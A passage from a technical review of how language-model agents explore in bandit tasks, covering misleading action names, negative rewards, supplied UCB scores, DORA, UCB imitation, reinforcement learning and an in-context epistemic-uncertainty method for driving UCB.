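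Following the names can still lower expected regret if they are right often enough. For Gemini in the clothing task, world-knowledge names give a lower expected regret than random strings if they are right more than about 84% of the time. For Qwen with ranked names in the bandit scenario, the threshold is about 80%. These thresholds depend heavily on how short the runs were. Over 100 turns, trying every arm once would add only 0.015 to regret, and if Qwen kept losing at the same rate under misleading names, the names would have to be right about 98% of the time. Austin and colleagues didn't test whether the models recover in longer runs.

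### Negative rewards

In another condition, Austin and colleagues subtracted 100 from every reward, so that the arms gave −25, −50 and −75. This didn't change the gaps between the arms or UCB1's choices, but the language models explored much more. Qwen's regret in the bandit scenario fell from 0.79 to 0.17 with misleading ranked names and rose from 0.00 to 0.15 with helpful ones, because Qwen now checked the other arms in both cases. Gemini's regret in the clothing task fell from 0.56 to 0.27. OLMo's regret with neutral names in the farm task fell from 0.47 to 0.14, so OLMo was able to explore but hadn't been doing so with the original rewards.

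Austin and colleagues tested the effects of the reward's sign and size by forcing the first choice onto the best-sounding arm, returning a reward between −2 and 2, and recording whether the model switched on the next turn. They ran 20 trials at each reward value, in steps of 0.1. OLMo and Qwen were far more likely to switch when the reward was negative. Gemini showed this effect only with world-knowledge names in the clothing task. The size of the reward had no consistent effect.

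Their explanation is that models judge rewards against a scale learned from text, in which a negative number usually means that something went wrong. A greedy agent that assumes every untried arm gives a reward of zero would behave similarly. If all rewards are positive, it stays with the first arm it tries, for an average regret of 0.5. If all are negative, it tries all three arms and settles on the best, for an average regret of 0.15. OLMo's results with neutral names in the farm task are close to both figures. This agent doesn't track its uncertainty, so extra exploration under negative rewards is not evidence that a model tracks what it doesn't know. The prompt also has a field for each arm's observed mean, and if that field shows zero for untried arms, that alone could produce the effect.

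### Warnings in the prompt

Austin and colleagues tried two additions to the prompt. The first was a warning that action names might be misleading and might not correlate with reward. The second was the same warning plus the instruction "Make sure to explore".

With both additions in the prompt, Qwen's regret under misleading ranked names in the bandit scenario fell from 0.79 to about 0.25, and OLMo's regret in the clothing task fell from 1.00 to 0.25. However, Qwen benefited less from helpful names, and its regret with them rose from 0.00 to about 0.17. The warning alone had inconsistent effects. It cut Gemini's regret in the clothing task from 0.56 to 0.18, a larger reduction than the two additions achieved together, but it raised Qwen's regret with misleading field names from 0.28 to 0.45.

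In the farm task, the instruction to explore lowered OLMo's regret even when the names were neutral, from 0.47 to about 0.16. Gemini already explored enough with neutral names, and the instruction made it perform slightly worse. An instruction like this changes how much a model explores but doesn't indicate when exploring is worthwhile, so the prompt writer has to know that already.

### Reading a name as evidence

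A natural interpretation is that a name changes the model's prior. Suppose an agent recommending shirts has received a reward of 50 every time it recommended the T-shirt and has never tried the tank top. If its belief about the tank top's reward is a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 25, the tank top has an even chance of being better, and Thompson sampling will soon try it. Now suppose the words "tank top" and "cold" lower both the mean and the standard deviation to 10. The chance that the tank top is better drops to about 3 in 100,000, and Thompson sampling will almost certainly not try it in ten turns. The name has reduced the epistemic uncertainty that should have led the agent to explore, even though the agent has never observed the tank top's reward.

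A reasoning trace from Gemini in the clothing task fits this account. The climate was cold, the T-shirt had given a reward of 50 and the flannel shirt 25, and the untried tank top would have given 75. Gemini wrote that it needed to balance exploring and exploiting, but dismissed the tank top as a poor candidate for exploration because it was "objectively the worst choice" for the cold. On the next turn it went back to the flannel shirt, reasoning that flannel suited the climate and might be better than its average reward so far. Returning to flannel is harder to defend than rejecting the tank top, since the rewards had shown no noise. But this is a single trace, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its choice.

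The experiment measured choices and regret, not beliefs. A name might reduce exploration by lowering a model's reward estimate, by making the model more certain of that estimate, or simply by making one word a more likely answer. Asking the models to predict each untried arm's reward, with a range, would help distinguish these explanations. Where researchers have tracked beliefs, the results haven't always suggested that models hold too strongly to their priors. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that models overreacted to new data.

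Theorists have worked out how much a bad prior can increase the regret of standard algorithms. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, studied a simplified case in which the prior gives probability $p$ to the true reward model. With a poor prior, worst-case regret over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{T/p}$, so lowering $p$ from 25% to 1% makes it about five times larger. UCB can do even worse if it counts misleading earlier data as real pulls. In a two-armed example from *Warm-starting Contextual Bandits* (2019), it doesn't play the better arm at all for on the order of $e^{1/\Delta}$ rounds, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the arms. For a gap of 0.1, $e^{1/\Delta}$ is about 22,000. The delay is this long because the unplayed arm's exploration bonus grows slowly and has to outweigh the misleading data.

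An explicit prior at least makes this trade-off visible. *LLM-PriorCB* has a language model estimate rewards from the text of contexts and actions before any feedback arrives. The estimates initialise a linear UCB algorithm, which then learns from observed rewards without consulting the model again. If the prior is wrong, the regret guarantee requires wider confidence intervals, but average regret still shrinks towards zero. On film recommendations and on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, the method had lower cumulative regret than both ordinary linear UCB and prompted language models.

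### Proposing options from a very large set

An agent with three arms can ignore their names and try them all, but an agent with thousands needs some prior knowledge to narrow them down. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) used language models for this. The model proposes a short list of $K$ candidates in advance, and UCB1 then chooses among them for 1,000 rounds, handling the uncertainty about which is best.

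In one task the arms were 1,682 films and the rewards came from a user's ratings, with an algorithm filling in missing ratings. UCB1 couldn't try every film even once in 1,000 rounds. The language model didn't know the user's taste and had to choose a varied list. With 10 films, lists from Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5 earned total rewards of about 735 and 672, compared with 570 for random lists. With 19 films, they earned 675 and 678, compared with 617 for a list with one random film from each genre.

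In a second task, GPT-4o read the abstract of a research paper and proposed titles. The reward was the similarity between a proposed title and the real one, measured by a separate model that turns text into vectors. Harris and Slivkins tested ten papers in each of 41 fields. Averaged over the fields, five proposals gave a reward of 0.75 per round. A retrieval method that picked five relevant and varied titles from other papers got 0.44.

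That is a large advantage, but little of it comes from exploration in the bandit sense. With only one proposed title, UCB1 has nothing to choose between, yet the average score was already 0.71. GPT-4o is good at writing titles, while the retrieval method could only return titles of other papers. A third task used open-ended questions such as "What is the purpose of art?", and its baseline was weaker still. It picked random points in the vector space and scored below 0.1, while the language models scored about 0.5 to 0.6.

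These results don't contradict those of Austin and colleagues, because the options' meanings help predict their rewards in all three tasks. If they didn't, the short list could do more lasting damage than a bad prior, since UCB1 can never try an option that the model left out, however many rounds it runs. For example, a model that rated tank tops as unsuitable for the cold would probably omit them, even if they had a high reward.

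### Choosing from data already collected

Harris and Slivkins also tested exploitation separately, by giving models a history of rewards and asking for the best choice now. With five buttons and a raw list of results, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often failed to pick the button with the highest average, especially when the history was long or the top two averages were close. GPT-5-mini picked the right button every time. GPT-4's errors partly explain why it explored badly from raw histories, since an agent that misjudges the averages can't exploit what it has learned.

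Contextual problems, where the best button depended on numbers shown on a screen, were harder. With two numbers, GPT-5 models generally beat GPT-4 models of similar size, and GPT-4 with a Python interpreter did better than GPT-5.2. Showing a model only the past rounds most similar to the current one also helped. But on a larger problem with five buttons and five numbers, GPT-4o chose correctly only about 60% of the time even with the best such summary, well below linear regression.

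The true rewards in those problems were linear, which favours linear regression. Harris and Slivkins therefore built a text version with non-linear rewards, many of which matched common sense. For example, petting a bear almost never earns a reward, while using a key usually does if there is a chest on the table. Linear regression chose correctly only 70% of the time but still beat GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o in every configuration. In a film task with 20 options and ratings from 0 to 5, regression averaged 4.06. GPT-5.2 reached 3.46 with the full history and 3.83 with the ten most similar past cases.

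## Supplying exploration scores to the model, or training it to explore

A language model may explore badly because it doesn't use a rule like UCB unless prompted, or because it can't apply the rule correctly. Putting the formula in the prompt fixes only the first problem. To fix the second, developers can have a program do the calculations or train the model to explore better.

### A formula and a calculator

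In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model delegate simple arithmetic questions to one of two peers, A and B. Each peer answers correctly with a fixed probability, so the task is a two-armed bandit. The prompt lists how often the model has asked each peer and how often that peer was right, and adds that a peer with few attempts may be underexplored. This prompt is close to the one that worked for GPT-4 in the five-button task.

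It didn't work here. In the main experiment, peer A was right 60% of the time and peer B 50%. GPT-4, GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-7B each played 30 runs of 50 rounds. The models tended to settle on one peer within a few rounds, often the worse one. Some wrong choices are understandable, because a gap of 10 percentage points is hard to detect in 50 rounds. But Qwen often stuck with A even when A was right only 10% of the time and B 50%.

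Choi and colleagues then widened the gap to 60% versus 40% and gave Qwen either the UCB formula in its prompt or each peer's UCB score from an external calculator. They counted a run as locked in if the model chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds.

| Selector | Locked in to the worse peer | Cumulative regret |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original prompt | 50.0% | 20.0 |
| Qwen with the UCB formula | 23.3% | 13.5 |
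| Qwen with calculated UCB scores | 0.0% | 9.9 |
| UCB without a language model | 0.0% | 9.8 |

Suppose that A has been right 12 times out of 20 and B twice out of 5. The version of UCB used here adds a bonus of $\sqrt{\ln t/n}$, so A scores $0.6 + \sqrt{3.22/20} \approx 1.00$ and B scores $0.4 + \sqrt{3.22/5} \approx 1.20$, and UCB picks B. A model with only the formula has to work out a logarithm and two square roots in every round, while a model with the calculator only has to compare 1.00 with 1.20.

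Choi and colleagues conclude that the model can act on exploration scores but can't reliably produce them. That seems right, but the calculator result says very little about the model's own ability to explore. All of the information about epistemic uncertainty comes from the calculator, and taking the model away leaves regret almost unchanged. (The regret figures also don't fit runs of 50 rounds, which could add at most 10 at 0.2 per wrong choice. Either these runs were longer or the paper counts regret differently.)

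Choi and colleagues' method uses a contextual version of UCB to choose peers. Giving the models the same information and prompting them to balance exploration and exploitation themselves often produced worse results than choosing peers at random.

### Having the scores and not using them

Models don't always follow the scores they are given. *EVOLvE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) had already tried similar help on larger problems. Its prompts listed each arm's average reward and exploration bonus separately, so the model only had to add the two numbers and pick the arm with the largest sum. The paper tested this on 16 bandits with 5 or 20 arms, and on two contextual bandits that involved recommending films.

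An agent's score is its win rate, the share of its comparisons with other agents in which it earned significantly more reward. A draw doesn't count as a win.

| Task and agent | Raw history | Counts and averages | Averages and bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bandits, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.7% | 34.8% | 32.2% |
| Plain bandits, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.5% | 60.0% | 59.6% |
| Films, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.0% | – | 46.4% |
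| Films, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.1% | – | 64.3% |

UCB had a win rate of 90.6% on the plain bandits, and its linear contextual version had 96.4% on the films. Supplying the bonuses helped a lot on the films, where computing them requires a regression for every film. On the plain bandits, it helped no more than supplying a list of counts and averages. If Flash had added each arm's average reward to its bonus and chosen the arm with the highest total, it would have played exactly like UCB. Instead, after 1,000 rounds of the tasks with 0-or-1 rewards, it had chosen the best arm 17% of the time, compared with 65% for UCB.

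Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured this failure directly. They had Gemma 2 27B write out the UCB algorithm, calculate every arm's score and then choose, over 50 rounds on each of 64 bandits. The calculations identified the right arm 87% of the time. When they did, the model chose that arm only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the highest-scoring arm among those it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives 64%). Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap.

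These two choices can differ only when the highest-scoring arm is one the model has never tried. So the gap measured here is mostly a reluctance to try new arms, not a general failure to follow scores. This may be why Qwen did so well with the calculator, because with two peers there is soon nothing new left to try. Consistent with this, Gemma 2 27B came close to matching UCB when Schmied and colleagues made the agent try every arm once at the start.

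### Adding randomness to whole actions

DORA Explorer, the method that Gurjar and colleagues propose, makes a model explore without training and without UCB scores. Their argument against raising the temperature is that it makes individual words more random, which may produce the same action in different words or an invalid one. DORA adds the randomness to complete actions instead. In the bandit version, each round goes like this:

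1. The model lists candidate actions.
2. A program scores each candidate from the log-probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens. The score $s$ is 0.8 times their mean minus 0.2 times their variance, with both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the candidates.
3. The program picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s}$.

The number $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 40 over the run, slowly at first. A quarter of the way through, $\lambda$ is about 0.7, so the highest-scoring button is at most twice as likely to be chosen as the lowest-scoring one. At the halfway point, the highest-scoring button is up to about 20 times as likely to be chosen, and by the end the choice is nearly greedy.

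Gurjar and colleagues tested DORA on the original five-button task and on a nine-button version, with 20 runs each. The figures are cumulative regret.

| Model and task | DORA | UCB | Thompson sampling | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, 5 buttons, 200 rounds | 15.3 | 13.7 | 17.6 | 20.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 5 buttons, 200 rounds | 14.7 | 13.7 | 17.6 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, 5 buttons, 500 rounds | 28.7 | 17.6 | 25.7 | 48.5 |
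| Llama-3.1 8B, 9 buttons, 500 rounds | 45.9 | 30.8 | 43.3 | 46.7 |

This is a big improvement on the same Llama model at temperature 0, which had a regret of 90 over 500 rounds with five buttons. DORA beat Thompson sampling in the short runs and lost to it in the long ones, and it never beat UCB. The short-run result with Llama slightly overstates DORA's performance, because Gurjar and colleagues chose the 0.8 weighting on the same task. Other weightings gave regrets between 16.6 and 19.3.

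DORA gives no bonus to buttons that have been tried less often. The amount of randomness depends on the round number, and each button's score depends on the log-probability the model assigns to naming it, which Gurjar and colleagues acknowledge isn't an exact measure of epistemic uncertainty. DORA therefore works more like epsilon-greedy with a shrinking $\varepsilon$, except that its random choices favour buttons the model is already likely to name.

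The schedule worked poorly in text adventure games, where the need to explore comes and goes. In TextWorld, a set of cooking games, it scored between 6% and 21% with three models. A version in which the model decides at each step whether to explore, and how much, scored between 42% and 70%. In a fuller comparison, that version raised Qwen's TextWorld score to 45%, from 31% with the best ordinary prompt. It wasn't always better; in TextWorldExpress, for example, Llama scored higher with an ordinary prompt. Choosing uniformly at random from the same kind of candidate list cut Qwen's TextWorld score to 15%, so the scoring matters too.

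### Training on UCB's choices

Nie and colleagues also tried to teach models UCB by example, either by putting five UCB runs in the prompt or by fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash to predict UCB's next choice from the history so far. The examples in the prompt helped Flash but hurt the stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose best win rate fell from 60.0% to 56.4% on plain bandits and from 64.3% to 25.0% on the films. Fine-tuning on raw histories raised Flash's win rate on plain bandits from 27.7% to 65.6%, higher than any result for Pro without fine-tuning but well below UCB's 90.6%.

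On the film task, fine-tuned Flash came much closer to linear UCB, with a win rate of 89.3% against 96.4%. But it depended on a program that did the regression and supplied the averages and bonuses in its prompt, during both training and testing. When it was trained and tested on raw histories instead, its win rate was only 28.6%.

Some of the improvement carried over to harder bandits. Flash trained on easy problems with five arms had a win rate of 48.4% on hard problems with 20 arms, compared with 34.0% for untrained Flash with summarised histories. On the film task, the test users were new to the model but came from the same dataset. These are fairly modest tests of transfer because the type of problem stayed the same.

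A model trained to imitate UCB can match it on familiar problems. Schmied and colleagues trained the small Gemma 2 2B model on 32,000 UCB runs, and its regret became comparable to UCB's, whether or not the training data included written calculations. This approach requires a good algorithm to copy, and none exists for many of the tasks that people want agents to do.

### Reinforcement learning on rewards

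Reinforcement learning needs only the rewards. The model writes its reasoning and chooses an arm, and training makes it more likely to produce reasoning that leads to high rewards. Schmied and colleagues measured two more failures in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, then trained the models this way.

The first was greediness. With 10 arms and 50 rounds, the 2B model tried 40% of the arms on average, and the 9B and 27B models tried 65%. They tried few new arms after the first ten rounds. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about a quarter of the arms. Training increased the share of arms the 2B model tried by 12 percentage points, after an initial fall.

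The second was frequency bias, a tendency to copy whichever action appears most often in the history. Schmied and colleagues generated random histories and repeated the last action up to 100 times. The 2B model copied the most frequent action 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The 27B model did so 14% of the time and was greedy instead. Training cut the 2B model's copying from 70% to 35% for histories with at most ten repetitions, but copying remained common with many repetitions.

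Training lowered regret for both models, but they still explored less well than UCB. With 20 arms, the untrained 9B and 27B models appeared to beat UCB only because UCB spends 20 of the 50 rounds trying each arm once. Schmied and colleagues also report that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but the 87% and 21% figures come from the 27B model, which they didn't train.

When the model received an extra reward of 1 for each arm it hadn't tried before, the share of arms it tried rose from 50% to 70%, and its regret moved closer to UCB's. This reward is a novelty bonus applied during training instead of when the model chooses an arm. The paper also reports large gains at noughts and crosses, but that model had trained on that game, so the result doesn't show that learning to explore in bandits transfers to games.

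### Low regret from greedier play

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, looked more closely at what models learn from this kind of training. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on five-armed bandits of 50 rounds, using three different training rewards. The simplest was the reward from the arm itself, which is noisy. The second removed the noise by using the arm's true mean, rescaled so that the best arm earns 1 and the worst earns 0:

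$$\tilde r_t = 1 - \frac{\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}}{\mu^* - \min_i \mu_i}.$$

The third was 1 if the model chose the same arm as UCB and 0 otherwise. A fourth version of the model was trained without reinforcement learning, by copying worked UCB calculations. The table shows results over 64 runs of 300 rounds, which is six times the training length. Suffix failures are counted from round 150.

| Agent | Best arm chosen | Greedy choices | Suffix failures |
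|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 63.1% | 65.4% | 0.0% |
| Trained on the arm's reward | 79.8% | 91.7% | 4.7% |
| Trained on the regret-based reward | 81.1% | 95.8% | 6.2% |
| Trained on matching UCB | 85.7% | 97.0% | 9.4% |
| Fine-tuned on UCB calculations | 81.3% | 95.5% | 6.2% |
| UCB | 80.6% | 95.4% | 4.7% |
| Thompson sampling | 78.5% | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Greedy | 71.7% | 98.3% | 25.0% |

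The trained models perform as well as UCB on average, and the one rewarded for matching UCB does better. But that model had suffix failures in six runs, compared with three for UCB and none for the untrained model. Luck could easily explain the difference from UCB, but probably not the difference from the untrained model.

Its written reasoning suggests why. In 98% of cases it used a formula that looks like UCB but has the exploration bonus

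$$C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n+1)}{n}} \quad\text{instead of}\quad C\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of times it has pulled the arm and $t$ is the round. With Chen and colleagues' value of $C = 0.5$, the UCB bonus of an arm pulled three times grows from 0.57 in round 50 to 0.69 in round 300. Under the learned formula, it stays at 0.34 until the model pulls the arm again. An arm that starts badly may therefore never get another chance.

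The training reward encouraged greedy choices. UCB mostly makes greedy choices once it has enough data, so a model can match most of its decisions by picking the arm with the best average. Early in training, the model often wrote the correct formula but got the arithmetic wrong. Later it settled on a greedier formula and still miscalculated the logarithms.

All of the trained models remained competitive when Chen and colleagues switched between normally distributed and 0-or-1 rewards, but some were less reliable than others. The model fine-tuned on UCB calculations with 0-or-1 rewards had not been trained on negative rewards. When tested with them, it often miscalculated the scores and then disregarded the results. The model trained to match UCB's choices, with no supervision of its calculations, handled the change better.

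### Learning from the model's own best runs

In *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, Park, Chen and colleagues (2025) have the model play each problem several times, fine-tune it on the runs with the lowest regret, and repeat the process. This method does not copy any algorithm. It needs the true mean rewards to calculate regret, but only during training.

Selecting runs by low regret can reward luck as well as good exploration, because a run that happens to start on the best arm and never leaves it has zero regret. Suffix failures still became less common in the tests, at least when counted from early rounds, so the lucky runs don't seem to have ruined the training.

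The improvement was small. Park and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B on three-armed bandits of 25 rounds, then tested them on longer runs with a different reward distribution. The highest regret in 50 runs fell from 195 to 172 for Gemma and from 228 to 187 for Qwen, compared with 41 and 55 for UCB. A test comparing the distributions of final regret before and after training gave $p = 0.28$ for both models, so the change could be due to chance. On average, Qwen's regret grew at about the same rate as UCB's, but its worst runs still had far higher regret.

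Park and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified case, a small attention model trained on the best decisions in hindsight learns a known low-regret algorithm. In that case the agent sees every option's reward in each round, so it doesn't need to explore. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026), which extends regret-based training to settings with several agents, still describes exploration as an unsolved problem for language models without such training.

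A more ambitious approach is to train across many attempts at the same task. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) let an agent play several episodes of a task and reflect on each before starting the next. Training also counts rewards from later episodes, so a poor first attempt can be worthwhile if the agent learns from it. Their agents did better on harder and unfamiliar tasks than agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) tests transfer more strictly by training on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack and testing on others such as Mastermind and mazes. An agent can't succeed at the new games just by reusing a fixed strategy, as a bandit agent can by applying the same UCB formula whatever the arms are called.

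## Splitting in-context uncertainty to drive UCB

A calculator can supply a language model with exploration scores, and training can make the model explore more, but neither approach uses the uncertainty in the model's own predictions. Jayasekera and colleagues build a UCB bonus from that uncertainty. For each button, they get the model's predicted reward and estimate how much of the uncertainty further presses would remove, which is the hard part. A program then adds the two values and picks the button with the highest score.

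### One set of weights, one prediction

Researchers usually measure epistemic uncertainty by how much predictions disagree across many plausible settings of a model's parameters. A deployed language model has only one setting, its trained checkpoint. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that treating this checkpoint as the entire posterior makes the epistemic term zero. All the uncertainty then counts as aleatoric, even where the model lacks knowledge.

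In a bandit, the useful posterior is over each arm's success rate given the history in the prompt, so the model's weights can stay fixed. If arm B has one success in two pulls, the decision to pull it again should depend on how far its success rate might be from 0.5. Fine-tuning several variants of the model and comparing them to estimate uncertainty takes a lot of compute, and it measures how much the model's predictions vary between training runs.

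### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

Some researchers think in-context learning is roughly Bayesian, meaning the model behaves as if it inferred a hidden parameter $\theta$ from the examples in its prompt and then predicted from its posterior over $\theta$. Nobody can observe $\theta$ directly, but de Finetti's theorem gives conditions under which it exists.

The key condition is exchangeability. A sequence of outcomes is exchangeable if its probability depends only on which outcomes occur and not on their order. By de Finetti's theorem, any infinite exchangeable sequence has the same distribution as one made by drawing $\theta$ once from some prior and then drawing every outcome independently given $\theta$.

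For example, suppose that after $s$ successes in $n$ pulls, a predictor assigns probability $(s+1)/(n+2)$ to success on the next pull. It gives success, failure, failure a probability of $\frac12\cdot\frac13\cdot\frac24=\frac1{12}$, and failure, failure, success a probability of $\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac14=\frac1{12}$. Every other reordering also leaves the probability unchanged. The formula has no explicit prior, but its predictions are exactly those of a Bayesian who starts from a uniform prior. The predictions therefore determine the posterior, and the remaining problem is to extract it.

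### Adding an imagined reward to the prompt

The method of Jayasekera and colleagues is to check how much the prediction would move if the model had one more observation. In a bandit, it works like this for each arm:

1. Get the model's prediction for the arm's next reward and compute its variance. This is the total uncertainty.
2. Choose an imagined query $z$, such as another pull of the same arm, and get the model's predicted distribution for the answer $u$.
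3. Add $z$ and one possible answer to the history in the prompt, and compute the variance of the new prediction for the original arm. Repeat for the other possible answers, or for a sample of them.
4. Average these variances, weighting each answer by its predicted probability. Call the result $V(z)$.
5. Repeat for several queries and keep the smallest $V(z)$. This is the estimate of aleatoric variance, and the total minus this estimate is the epistemic variance.

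No real data has arrived, so it may seem odd that this reveals anything. But a prediction based on thin evidence shifts a lot when one more result comes in, while a prediction based on plenty of evidence hardly moves. Applied to the running example with a uniform prior, with another pull of the same arm as the query, the method gives these values:

| | Arm A (50 of 100) | Arm B (1 of 2) |
|---|---|---|
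| Predicted success rate now | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| After an imagined success | 0.505 | 0.600 |
| After an imagined failure | 0.495 | 0.400 |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average variance after one imagined pull | 0.24998 | 0.24 |
| Estimated epistemic variance | 0.00002 | 0.01 |
| Exact epistemic variance | 0.0024 | 0.05 |

The estimate correctly puts B far above A, although it is too low for both. It can never be too high if the model is truly Bayesian, and the reason takes only a few steps. After any imagined answer, the remaining variance splits in the usual way into outcome noise and leftover uncertainty about $\theta$. The imagined answers come from the model's own predictions, so the updated posteriors average out to the current one, and the outcome noise averages out to the current aleatoric variance. That leaves

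$$V(z) = \text{aleatoric variance} + \mathbb{E}_u\big[\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[y\mid\theta]\mid \mathcal{D},z,u)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the real history. The last term is a variance, so it can't be negative, and $V(z)$ is at least as large as the aleatoric variance. This holds for every query, which is why it makes sense to take the smallest $V(z)$. Subtracting an upper bound on aleatoric variance from the total gives a lower bound on epistemic variance.

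Jayasekera and colleagues prove the same result for entropy, where the estimate equals the mutual information between the next reward and the imagined answer. An imagined answer can carry information about the next reward only through what it reveals about $\theta$, so the estimate can't exceed the mutual information between the reward and $\theta$.

The bound's tightness depends on the number of real and imagined pulls. For an arm with 0-or-1 rewards, a uniform prior and $n$ real pulls, $m$ imagined pulls recover a fraction $m/(n+2+m)$ of the epistemic variance. One imagined pull recovers a fifth of it for B and less than a hundredth for A. More imagined pulls would tighten the bound, but Jayasekera and colleagues use one query at a time to keep the search manageable.

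### Shuffling the history and filtering the queries

Language models are not exchangeable predictors. If the same examples appear in a different order, the prediction changes. Jayasekera and colleagues make two corrections.

The first is to shuffle the history several times and average the predictions. With enough shuffles, the order has almost no influence on the average. In an ablation on a simple classification problem, shuffling also brought the predictions with and without imagined data closer together, as they should be for a Bayesian.

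The second correction filters the queries. Asking a question should not change the prediction before the imagined answer is known, so the predictions averaged over the possible answers should equal the prediction before the query. For arm B, the predictions of 0.6 and 0.4 average to 0.5, the value before the query. Predictions of 0.7 and 0.5 would average to 0.6, which Bayesian updating could not produce. Jayasekera and colleagues measure the discrepancy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and discard queries where it is too large.

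The filter has two weaknesses. It keeps the queries with the smallest discrepancies rather than applying a fixed threshold, so some get through however badly the model behaves. It also misses symmetric overreaction. Suppose the prediction for arm A rose to 0.8 after one imagined success and fell to 0.2 after one imagined failure. The average would still be 0.5 and the query would pass, but the estimated epistemic variance would be 0.09 instead of at most 0.0024. Jayasekera and colleagues acknowledge that passing the filter is necessary for Bayesian behaviour but doesn't guarantee it.

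The choice of query involves a similar risk. In tests with two Qwen2.5 models, repeating the original question usually gave the lowest aleatoric estimate, normally a sign of the tightest bound, but it also tended to give the largest KL discrepancies. A model that copies the imagined answer would produce both results. Jayasekera and colleagues prefer small perturbations of the original question, which gave slightly higher estimates and usually smaller discrepancies.

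The split looks sensible on synthetic data. With 15 examples from a one-dimensional classification problem, epistemic uncertainty was low near the examples and rose with distance from them, while aleatoric uncertainty peaked at the boundary between the classes. As the number of examples grew, epistemic uncertainty fell and aleatoric uncertainty stayed fairly stable. In a regression problem with gaps in the data and much noisier outcomes in one region, the method distinguished the noisy region from the gaps.

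Results on real questions were less consistent. Jayasekera and colleagues filled the prompt with questions from one dataset and tested whether uncertainty could pick out questions from another. They scored this by the chance that an unfamiliar question gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. Epistemic uncertainty beat total uncertainty in four of six pairings, scoring 0.600 against 0.355 in one of them. In the other two it did worse than guessing, scoring 0.395 and 0.471, while total uncertainty scored 0.570 and 0.679.

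### The buttons test

For the bandit test, Jayasekera and colleagues returned to the five-button task that GPT-4 had played as a prompted agent. They set a base rate $p$ of 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7. The best button gives a reward with probability $p+0.1$ and the other four with probability $p-0.1$. In each round, a program presses the button with the highest score

$$Q(a) + \alpha\,U(a),$$

where $Q$ is the language model's predicted mean reward, $U$ is either the epistemic or the total variance, and $\alpha$ is 2 or 5. The language model never chooses a button itself.

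The main results use Qwen2.5-14B, with ten runs of 200 rounds per setting. The comparison includes UCB1 and a greedy algorithm, with 5,000 runs each, and an instruction-tuned version of Qwen that chooses buttons directly, using the prompt that worked for GPT-4.

The table gives average regret per round. Always pressing a wrong button would give 0.2, and pressing at random would give 0.16. The second figure in each pair is the average over the worst 30% of runs, or three runs for the language models. The last column gives the share of suffix failures, counted from the halfway point, at the three base rates in order.

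| Agent | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.6$ | $p=0.7$ | Suffix failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic variance, α = 2 | 0.087 / 0.147 | 0.068 / 0.149 | 0.050 / 0.092 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Epistemic variance, α = 5 | 0.124 / 0.152 | 0.105 / 0.140 | 0.092 / 0.135 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Total variance, α = 2 | 0.100 / 0.196 | 0.035 / 0.198 | 0.076 / 0.199 | 30%, 10%, 30% |
| Total variance, α = 5 | 0.100 / 0.198 | 0.158 / 0.199 | 0.151 / 0.195 | 70%, 80%, 70% |
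| Instructed Qwen | 0.107 / 0.161 | 0.076 / 0.111 | 0.087 / 0.132 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| UCB1 | 0.094 / 0.128 | 0.094 / 0.127 | 0.094 / 0.122 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Greedy | 0.101 / 0.199 | 0.092 / 0.199 | 0.085 / 0.199 | 46%, 40%, 37% |

Epistemic variance with $\alpha=2$ has the lowest mean regret at base rates of 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.6, the lowest figure by far is 0.035, for total variance with $\alpha=2$, but it is incompatible with the worst-case regret of 0.198 beside it. If three of the ten runs averaged 0.198, the mean over all ten would be at least 0.059, even if the other seven had zero regret. The table for Llama-3.1-8B has the same mean regret, median reward and suffix failure rate in this row, but its worst-case regret is 0.088, which is consistent with that mean. Llama's figures may have been entered in Qwen's row by mistake.

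The instructed agent also did well. At 0.6, its worst-case regret of 0.111 was lower than that of both epistemic settings, and it had no suffix failures. It also takes much less compute, because it needs one response per round, while the epistemic method with five shuffles and five candidate queries, for example, needs 80 predictions to score one button. Jayasekera and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but the tables for those models repeat the same figures for the instructed agent, although each run was supposed to use a different model. The comparison with the instructed agent therefore rests on ten runs per base rate.

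Many of the gaps in mean regret are small given how few runs there were. At 0.7 with $\alpha=2$, the difference between 0.050 and 0.076 is smaller than its standard error. The suffix failures are much stronger evidence. Across all three models and all settings, agents using epistemic variance had no suffix failures in 180 runs, while agents using total variance had 68.

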